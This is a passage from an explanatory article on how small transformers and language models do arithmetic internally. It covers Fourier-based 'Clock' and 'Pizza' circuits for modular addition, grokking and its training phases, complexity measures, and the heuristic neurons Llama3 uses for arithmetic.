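A higher frequency does not solve the problem on its own. Frequency 14 puts 17 and 18 well apart, but eight steps of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a turn, which leaves 25 only 3.2° from 17. Since 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the numbers over the same 113 positions, so the right answer always has a close neighbour on each side. The frequency determines which numbers those neighbours are. For example, 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel when added, and its total falls far below that of 17.

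### Where the multiplication happens

A weight matrix can compute the weighted sums in steps 3 and 4. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention heads and MLP neurons can each approximate this multiplication.

An attention head multiplies the content it copies from a position by the amount of attention that position gets, both of which depend on the input. In this network, each head gives every number a fixed attention score, regardless of the other number. This part is a lookup table with 113 entries, although the entries closely follow a wave of a single frequency. The difference between the scores of the two inputs determines how the head divides its attention between them. In two heads, which cover frequencies 35 and 52, the copied content is mostly a wave of the same frequency as the scores, so the output contains the products needed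 for step 2. The other two heads mainly amplify the sines and cosines from step 1, and the neurons produce the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

A neuron can do so with nothing more than addition and ReLU. Suppose it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(w_k a + \varphi) + \cos(w_k b + \psi)\big)$$

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the wave for *b* is at its lowest value, −1, the sum is never positive and the neuron stays silent whatever *a* is. If the wave for *b* is at its highest value, the neuron's output follows the wave for *a* in full. So *b* controls how much *a* matters, which is roughly what multiplication does.

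One such neuron is a poor multiplier, but the errors average out over many neurons with different shifts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the shifts are random and each neuron's output weight for candidate *c* is cos(*w*ₖ*c* + φ + ψ), the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The waves don't have to be smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for square waves, where a neuron's response depends only on which half of the circle each number is in.

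In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 433 of the 512 neurons closely matched a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency. For example, 44 neurons used frequency 14, and their connections to the output consisted almost entirely of waves of that frequency.

### Evidence that the network uses this method

Waves appear throughout the weights. A circle of 113 positions has 56 distinct frequencies, since frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* give the same waves. Only six were noticeably present in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that converts neuron activity into scores has 113 rows and 512 columns, but ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, account for nearly all of it.

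Waves alone would be weak evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) argues that an algorithmic solution must also combine a factor from *a* with a factor from *b*. The networks in that study receive pictures of two numbers and generate a picture of their sum. Their attention layers contained the separate sines and cosines, and their feed-forward layers contained the products of these. Nanda and colleagues made a similar check on their transformer. They measured the neurons' activity along each of the ten directions that the output matrix uses, and the sine or cosine of the combined angle explained between 93% and 98% of the variation.

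They also replaced the network's scores with the formula from step 4. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer, while the formula has only five adjustable numbers, the weights of the five frequencies. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and using it lowered the loss from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047. The part of the scores that the formula leaves out was apparently making the answers slightly worse.

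The ablations described earlier, which removed either the key frequencies or all the others, are evidence against a lookup table. A table's entries wouldn't generally follow a few waves, so describing them takes waves of nearly every frequency. Removing five frequencies should therefore do little damage to a table, while removing all the others should destroy it. The network showed the opposite pattern, as did four more networks that started from different random weights. Without their key frequencies, these four had losses between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 that results from giving every candidate the same probability. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered their losses by 70% or more.

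The choice of frequencies is largely accidental. One of the four networks used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The method recurred in two-layer networks and in networks trained on addition modulo 53 and 109. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same wave pattern in the weights after every training run, with one frequency per neuron. The pattern also appears in networks that do more than add. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a network on a task that combines variable assignments with addition, and one of the network's neurons almost perfectly matched the theoretical pattern for frequency 11.

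A formula with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so it needs to be tested on pairs that weren't used to fit it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) did this for addition modulo 31, fitting the trigonometric formula to a network's scores on the training pairs only. The formula then gave the right answer for every other pair, in every run. But the fit could not show which of two proposed versions of the method a network used, because the formula for each explains 81% of the variation in scores generated by the other.

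### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They called the method that uses trigonometric products the Clock, and found that some networks seemed to use a different method, which they called the Pizza. Both methods start by placing the numbers on circles. The Clock then adds the angles of the two numbers, while the Pizza takes the midpoint between their positions.

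A 12-hour clock face shows why midpoints help. The pairs 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 both add up to 4, and their midpoints both lie towards 2 o'clock. The pair 6 + 10 gives 16, which is also 4 on the clock, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 4 have midpoints on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line through the centre. The lines cut the disc into thin slices, and the slice that contains the midpoint gives the answer.

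A Pizza network has to treat the two ends of each line alike, which it can do with absolute values. These are easy for neurons, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The midpoint's direction is half the combined angle, so the network also needs to double it. For this, Zhong and colleagues give the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

which is fairly rough. At 20°, the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 0.77. The resulting score for each candidate is

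$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, and it makes the score useless for identifying the sum when they are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it, and their scores are nearly the same for every possible answer.

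A network with several circles can use some to compensate where others are weak. One of the Pizza networks mainly used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Modulo 59, these are weakest for numbers that are 26, 10 and 2 apart respectively (or 33, 49 and 57, measured the other way round the circle). At each of these distances, at least one of the other circles gives a clear signal. For numbers 10 apart, for example, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3 but 0.93 at frequency 17. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to a single circle, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between *a* and *b*. On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

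Zhong and colleagues found that the method a network learned depended on its attention, which they varied between normal and constant. Constant attention gives every position the same weight. Networks with mostly normal attention showed signs of the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention showed signs of the Pizza. Wider networks needed attention closer to normal before the Clock appeared.

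Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used a noisy version of the same method.

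The difference between the Clock and the Pizza may also be smaller than it first seemed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that supposedly produce Clocks and Pizzas. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, using the neurons' values just before ReLU. In both of these designs, most neurons fired most strongly when *a* and *b* were equal or nearly equal. A neuron does this when it shifts the waves for *a* and *b* by the same amount, and the researchers prove that a group of such neurons represents the two numbers by their midpoint, as in the Pizza. They also found the same disc of midpoints in a Clock network and a Pizza network taken from the original study.

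If this is right, attention contributes less of the multiplication than Nanda and colleagues thought, and ReLU contributes more. The two kinds of network would still not be identical, because networks can share a first step and use its result differently later. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score varied for reasons other than the distance between *a* and *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network.

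### Narrowing down the answer with remainders

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and similar circuits all carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the theorem, when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders on division by each of those numbers together determine the answer.

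Addition modulo 15, which is 3 × 5, can be done using remainders on division by 3 and by 5. For example, 8 + 11 = 19, which is 4 modulo 15. On division by 3, both 8 and 11 leave 2, and 2 + 2 = 4 leaves 1, so the answer must be in the set {1, 4, 7, 10, 13}. On division by 5, they leave 3 and 1, which add up to 4, so the answer must also be in {4, 9, 14}. Only 4 is in both sets. Each set is a coset, which here means all the numbers from 0 to 14 that leave the same remainder on division by 3, or by 5. Even if the small sums are stored in tables, those tables need only 9 and 25 entries, compared with 225 for addition modulo 15.

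A wave can pick out a coset exactly. Modulo 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. But 113 is prime, so no wave repeats this way modulo 113. McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. At frequency 14, the numbers 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 are neighbours, each 3.2° from the next. A neuron that responds strongly to 17 also responds to the others, a little less with each step away. At other frequencies, 17 has different neighbours. Adding up the waves is then like finding the number that belongs to every coset, except that numbers belong to approximate cosets to different degrees. In the table of scores above, 33 scores almost as high as 17 at frequencies 14, 35 and 42, but much lower at the other two.

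The team initially expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the modulus allowed it. With a modulus of 66, the networks did prefer frequencies that give exact cosets, but they often learned only one of these, alongside others that give approximate cosets. The neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The team concluded that the networks follow the same template whether or not the theorem strictly applies.

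McCracken and colleagues prove that enough randomly chosen frequencies will separate the right answer from all the others, and that the number required grows with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead over every other answer of at least 10% of its own score. For a modulus of 12,769, the square of 113, eight are enough, whereas a lookup table would grow from 12,769 entries to about 163 million. When the team trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted.

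However, networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings learn every possible frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or layers changes this. Their theorem also does not cover how many neurons each frequency needs.

Whether all these networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures. In the same way, the Clock and the Pizza can be two implementations of one algorithm. This broader description is useful because it predicts how many frequencies networks learn and which ones they tend to learn. But it leaves out the Pizza's blind spots, which one would need to know about to predict a particular network's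 errors.

### Beyond addition

Addition modulo 113 is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every combination can be undone. Rearrangements of a row of objects also form a group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can matter. Swapping the first two of three objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the swaps in reverse order.

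Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), generalized the trigonometric method to any finite group. The general version replaces angles with representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. For modular addition, these are the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate a plane, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. To score a candidate *c*, a network multiplies the matrices for *a* and *b* by the inverse of the matrix for *c*, then adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the result is then the identity matrix. For rotations, the total is 2cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the score in the trigonometric method.

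Stander, Yu and colleagues disputed that networks do this for rearrangements. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects, and concluded that the networks use cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that put the first object in third place form a coset. If a network identifies several cosets that contain the result, it can narrow 120 possibilities down to one. McCracken and colleagues take this as support for their account, and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will explain how networks learn every group, though they tested only modular addition.

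The matrix account still has support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers groups in which the order of combining elements matters, including one with 21 elements whose representations include 3 × 3 matrices. A network uses only some of the available representations, just as it uses only some of the frequencies in modular addition. Which ones it uses depends on the random starting weights, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers can still only find this out after training.

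Similar methods appear even where the numbers do not form a group. Numbers do not form a group under multiplication modulo 6, for example, because multiplying by 2 turns both 1 and 4 into 2, so it cannot be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) describes wave-based mechanisms in transformers that learn this kind of multiplication.

### What is general about the method

The trigonometric formula works for any modulus, but a trained network implements it for only one. The angles in the embedding matrix and the waves in the output matrix both depend on the modulus, which here is 113. To work modulo 109, the network would need new angles for every number, and Nanda and colleagues trained a separate network for each modulus they tried. The algorithm is general in the sense that a network trained on a sample of a small, finite set of inputs can handle all of them.

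The embedding matrix still grows in proportion to the modulus, as a table with one entry per number would, but the network stores no separate entry for each pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows mathematically that shared waves can represent the entire addition table. In the trained network, every pair uses the same five frequencies. The cosine and sine of a combined angle are intermediate quantities that the network can reuse, because they are the same for 50 + 80 as for 60 + 70, or for any other pair whose answer is 17.

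The neurons only roughly compute products, and the scores only roughly follow the formula. The network's answers are still exact because they depend only on which score is highest. In the example of 50 + 80, the right answer's score is 2.41 above the next highest, so both scores could be off by 1.2 and the answer would still be 17.

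## How training moves a network from memorizing to computing

The modular-addition network did not use trigonometry from the start. Early in training, it answered its training pairs correctly but did badly on other pairs. Its accuracy on these other pairs reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this kind of delayed jump and named it grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after leaving for vacation without stopping a training run.

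The most dramatic example was a small transformer that learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible questions. It answered nearly all of its training questions correctly within 1,000 training steps. It made very little progress on the other questions for 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on these unseen questions rose between about step 100 and step 100,000.

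The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. One task was to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained 25% to 30% of the questions, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to near-perfect accuracy on unseen questions by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen questions rose more closely together.

### Three phases behind the jump

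Going by accuracy alone, nothing happens in the network for thousands of epochs. Nanda and colleagues found otherwise. They already knew which five frequencies the finished modular-addition network relied on, so they could check how much it relied on them at earlier points in training. They used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores keep only the waves that the trigonometric method produces at the five key frequencies. It falls as the general circuit begins to work.
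- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the scores lose the five key frequencies and keep everything else. Removing so few frequencies barely affects memorized answers, so excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as it comes to rely on trigonometry.

Together, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
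|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network already got the training pairs right, but it gradually switched from recalling memorized answers to computing them with trigonometry. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped later, during cleanup, when it lost the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* reports the same phases, with the jump also during cleanup, in networks that learned other group operations.

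*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified model that helps explain why a gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. In the model, a general circuit gives the right answer to every pair, while a memorizing circuit gives the right answer to training pairs and a confident wrong answer to all others. On an unseen pair, the general circuit gives the right answer a score *g*, and the memorizing circuit gives some wrong answer a score *m*. If *g* rises steadily from 0 to 10 while *m* falls from 10 to 0 at the same rate, the network gets every unseen pair wrong until the two scores cross at 5, and then gets every one right.

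No one could have used these measures to predict the jump, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

### Why the general circuit wins

A network that already answers every training pair correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss for that pair from 0.010 to 0.001. The simplest way to do this is to make the weights larger, which makes the scores larger. Weight decay, a common addition to training, works against this by penalizing large weights:

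$$\text{total loss} = \text{average of } (-\ln p) + \frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here *p* is the probability of the right answer, the θ's are the network's weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes training favour the circuit that produces the largest scores for a given total of squared weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient circuit.

They argue that a memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example requires more storage. A general circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Suppose, for example, that memorization adds 1 unit of squared weight for each training pair, while a general circuit with equally large scores takes 1,000 units however many pairs there are. With 500 training pairs, memorization is more efficient, since it needs only 500 units.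 With 3,830 pairs it needs 3,830 units, and the general circuit is much more efficient. Both need the same amount at 1,000 pairs, which would be the critical dataset size. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so it does not change the critical size.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that the trigonometric method accounted for more than 95% of the size of their scores. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce scores of a given size, while dataset size made no difference in the general networks. The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

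The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, a reversal that Varma and colleagues called ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small subset of those pairs. If the subset was below the critical size, memorization should be more efficient than the general method, and the network should lose that method even though it had seen no conflicting examples. As predicted, final accuracy on the pairs left out dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero as the subsets got smaller. The drop occurred at the same subset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay.

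Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. The researchers trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs, such as 83%. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking. The theory allowed mixtures but did not require them, and some of these networks might have improved with more training.

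Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but the delay occurs only if the general circuit also takes longer to learn. When Varma and colleagues made both circuits equally fast to learn in their simplified model, the delay disappeared. They do not know why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks.

The theory's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization (a change to training that discourages overfitting). But Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay in their division example, although weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data needed on another task. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may itself weakly favour efficient circuits. That would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but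 they did not test this idea.

### Complexity rises, then falls

If a network replaces thousands of stored answers with one compact method, it should become simpler. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) by compressing networks. In principle, a network's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of the compressed network gives an upper limit.

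Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because most of the file is random detail left over from the starting weights and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network first. They approximated its weight matrices with fewer components and rounded the numbers, keeping the training loss within a fixed distance of the original, and then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program.

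They applied this to transformers that learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose as the networks memorized their training data and fell as they began to answer unseen questions correctly. Networks trained without regularization also became more complex, but they stayed that way and never generalized.

The researchers connect this to a principle called minimum description length, which says that the best model of some data minimizes

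$$\text{bits to describe the model} + \text{bits to describe the data, given the model}$$

A lookup table saves nothing by this standard. The answers to 3,830 pairs modulo 113 take about 26,000 bits, so storing them in a table reduces the second term to zero but adds the same amount to the first. A general circuit can do better if its description is shorter than about 26,000 bits.

Some of the fall in complexity may come from how DeMoss and colleagues trained the networks. Besides using weight decay, they added noise to the weights and penalized matrices that needed many components, and their complexity measure counts some of the same things. The training method cannot explain why complexity first rose, or why it fell just as the networks generalized. In networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone, a cruder measure that used only rounding did not show this rise and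 fall. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found that several other measures of complexity also dropped together when transformers generalized on modular arithmetic, but it presents simplification as a hypothesis about training, not a proven cause.

### Grokking in other kinds of model

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also grok. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, a model learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the possible pairs of numbers, with one fixed picture for each number. It soon produced the right picture for the training pairs, but stayed near chance on the remaining pairs for a long time before jumping to near-perfect accuracy. With four pictures for each number, the delay largely disappeared.

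With 256 pictures for each number, the original one-layer design failed to generalize, and making it wider did not help. Adding an MLP layer before the attention layer did. The new layer grouped different pictures of the same number together, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94%. A network with plenty of weights may therefore fail to find a general method because its layers are arranged wrongly. The study analyzed the finished networks, which used trigonometry, so it is better evidence for how training starts and ends than for the three phases in between.

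A delayed jump in accuracy does not always mean that a general method has replaced memorized answers. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalization in much simpler statistical models, including linear regression. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduced it in linear networks that could not memorize their noisy training data. These networks learned one pattern in the data, got stuck, and later learned another. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that some transformers showed the jump without forming the circuit that researchers expected.

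The delay also results partly from how training begins. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explained grokking through the overall size of a network's weights. They induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

### When memorization stays

The simplest reason memorization persists is that there is no rule to find, as with random labels. Even then, a network may use its general method to store the exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorized some wrong answers in a task that required connecting two facts through a shared entity. When the researchers erased that entity from the models' activations, the models also became much worse at recalling the wrong answers, so these memorized errors depended partly on the general method's intermediate results.

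A network can also fail to find a rule that exists. Power and colleagues' networks never learned to generalize on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even with 95% of the questions in the training set. A formula that is short on paper can still be hard to build out of attention heads and neurons. The networks may also have needed more than the 100,000 training steps they had.

For tasks with a rule that networks can learn, the amount of data seems to matter most. Ungrokking is the clearest evidence, because the researchers changed only the data. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that, in MLPs learning modular arithmetic, doubling the network's width made grokking about 1.2 times as fast, while doubling the share of questions in the training set made it about four times as fast. The exact relationship isn't universal, since it implies that going from 27% of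 the questions to 26% would lengthen training by about 8%, far less than Power and colleagues found for rearrangements.

Capacity has a less obvious effect. One might expect any network with room for a lookup table to memorize first. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* found that many small transformers with enough room learned modular division without any delay. The study explains this as a race. It estimated memorization time by training the same networks on random labels, and found that

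$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\, e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}$$

where *f* is the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels take up. If the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, memorization takes about 37 epochs. If they fill half, it takes about 3,100, which gives the general method time to develop first. Larger networks memorize faster and so are more likely to grok. The researchers predicted that for prime moduli above about 168, no size of network would show a delay in every run. They confirmed this for 197 and 199. Memorization is therefore not a necessary stage on the way to a general algorithm.

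In one experiment in *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) found that larger networks never got past memorization. They trained transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out the four questions that combine 5 and 7. At its best, a network with about 1,500 parameters answered all four correctly. Networks with between 5,000 and 10 million parameters got them all wrong, and the largest still did after 1.5 million training steps. When the training data also included 50 facts about capital cities, even the smallest network failed.

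Barron and White conclude that large networks tend to memorize, but the task may be the reason. It has only 196 training questions, and Varma and colleagues note that when a task has few possible inputs, even training on all of them may not make a general circuit more efficient than memorizing. The test was also very small, with only four unseen questions. The smallest network had not learned addition in general either. On questions with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions.

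Finally, a network may not keep the general method it has learned. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) continued training networks long after they had grokked, and their accuracy on unseen examples fell substantially. This happened without the reduction in training data that causes ungrokking. The paper links the decline in one type of network to parts of the weights that had memorized particular training examples.

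### From grokking to deep learning in general

Some researchers think grokking is a small example of what deep learning does in general. They describe training as program synthesis, a search for compact procedures that explain the data. The ideal form of this search is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, but no computer can carry it out. The trigonometric circuit and the fall in complexity fit this view. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks that researchers chose for their compact solutions, and nobody has shown that gradient descent consistently favours short programs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of theory, modelled on physics, that predicts broad statistics of training instead of identifying individual algorithms. It describes the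 study of circuits as a complement to this theory, much as biology complements physics.

Varma and colleagues give a reason why grokking may not be typical. Their explanation of grokking depends on a gap between two kinds of circuit, one quick to learn but inefficient and the other slow to learn but efficient. If there were circuits in between, accuracy could improve gradually. They expect language models to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency and learning speed, since predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. In arithmetic, for example, the language model Pythia gradually builds up a collection of heuristics during training.

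## How language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules

Unlike the modular-addition networks, which trained on a single task, language models pick up arithmetic while training on text of every kind. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) investigates how this arithmetic works in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training on it. The questions were prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The Llama3 models read and write each of these numbers as a single token, so they must produce 158 in one step. The most detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which answered 95% of the questions correctly.

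### From 226 − 68 to 158

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers copied in activity, one part at a time, from prompts with other answers, such as "21 + 17 =". The calculation has three stages:

1. **The first MLP layer describes each number separately.** One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8.
2. **Attention heads copy the question to the equals sign.** One head copies the first number, one the minus sign and one the second number. The researchers cut off the information that reached these tokens from earlier positions, and performance did not change. The heads therefore deliver the separate ingredients, not a partly finished subtraction.
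3. **MLP neurons in the second half of the network raise the scores of possible answers.** For example, a neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. A probe could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The researchers then replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts. They measured how close the right answer's score came to the highest score, on a scale where 0 matches a model with every part at its average activity and 1 matches the intact model. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. It needed six attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, but 20 for multiplication. It still contained every MLP layer, so the researchers kept only the most influential neurons in the middle and late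 layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly the same result.

Several neurons can identify 158 together, so no single neuron has to. Suppose that one rule adds a point to results from 150 to 180, a second adds a point to results that end in 8, and a third adds a point to results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then 158 gets three points and every other number gets at most two. For example, 168 and 178 get no point from the third rule, 155 gets none from the second, and 188 gets none from the first.

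### Five types of rule

Following the key-value view of MLP neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and identified five types of rule:

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number in the question, or the result, lies in a certain interval | Result from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Result divisible by 8 |
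| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Result with 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, raises the score of 0 |
| Multiple results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Result of 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to the result usually raise the scores of matching answers directly. Those that respond to only one of the two numbers often instead write information that later layers use.

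An automatic procedure then compared each neuron with each possible rule. It counted a match if at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly fitted the rule. For rules about results, it also considered how much the neuron promoted the right answer. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule. The researchers could not recognize a pattern in the rest.

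The 91% figure depends on the researchers' choices. They defined the types after looking at the neurons, and each type covers many possible intervals, remainders or digit patterns. They had no correct labels to check against, so they chose the 60% threshold by estimating the errors by hand. They acknowledge that the model's categories may differ from the ones people find easy to recognize.

Arora and colleagues also found such neurons when they traced circuits in a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a different measure of each neuron's contribution. The neurons are therefore not an artefact of one method. On additions of numbers from 0 to 99, they found neurons for each of the ten possible last digits of the sum. One neuron, for example, contributed when the sum ended in 2 and almost never otherwise. They also found neurons for the tens digit and for whether the sum was odd or even.

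### What happens without some of the rules

If a model does arithmetic with these rules, removing one should mainly reduce its accuracy on the questions that rule applies to. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. They used 100 questions that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. On the questions that fitted, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on the others.

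The drop was only partial for two reasons. Some neurons do not respond to every question that their rule covers, so removing them has little effect on the questions they miss. Rules also overlap, so whether an answer survives the loss of one rule depends on which others apply to it. In the example above, suppose a fourth rule favours results with 5 as the tens digit. Removing the remainder rule would still leave 158 with three points and every other number with at most two, but removing the last-digit rule would leave 152, 155 and 158 tied.

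In a second experiment, the researchers disabled several rules at once. For each question, they worked out which rules should apply and switched off the neurons that best matched them. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons for other rules. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment, because it shows that researchers can use the list of rules to predict which neurons matter for a particular question. It does not show that the neurons work independently. A neuron in a late layer that responds to results from 150 to 180 could get some of its information from earlier neurons that have already narrowed down the answer.

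### Weak support for the right answer

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B gets arithmetic questions wrong because too few of its heuristics apply to them. They compared 50 questions the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules fitted the question, but together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. Some did not respond to a question that fitted their rule, and others responded but raised the right answer's score only a little.

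The difference and the sample were both small. The measurement also covered only the right answer's score, but the model answers correctly only if that score is higher than all the others. Rules that strongly raise a wrong number's score could cause an error even when the right number's score is normal.

Studies of other models have also found that some of the correct information can survive an error. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, which it does one digit at a time. They propose that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the carry from the columns to the right, then rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98, a small error can push the estimate above 1, and the model carries a 1 when it should carry nothing. Mistakes clustered around such borderline cases, and a probe could often still recover the correct digit from the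 model's activity.

A model can also get a digit's parity right when the digit itself is wrong. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a multiplication wrong, its digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A model would show this pattern if a parity rule worked but the rules that pick the exact digit failed. However, the researchers looked only at answers, and they found no such effect in the Llama and Gemma models they tested.

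### A gradual build-up in Pythia

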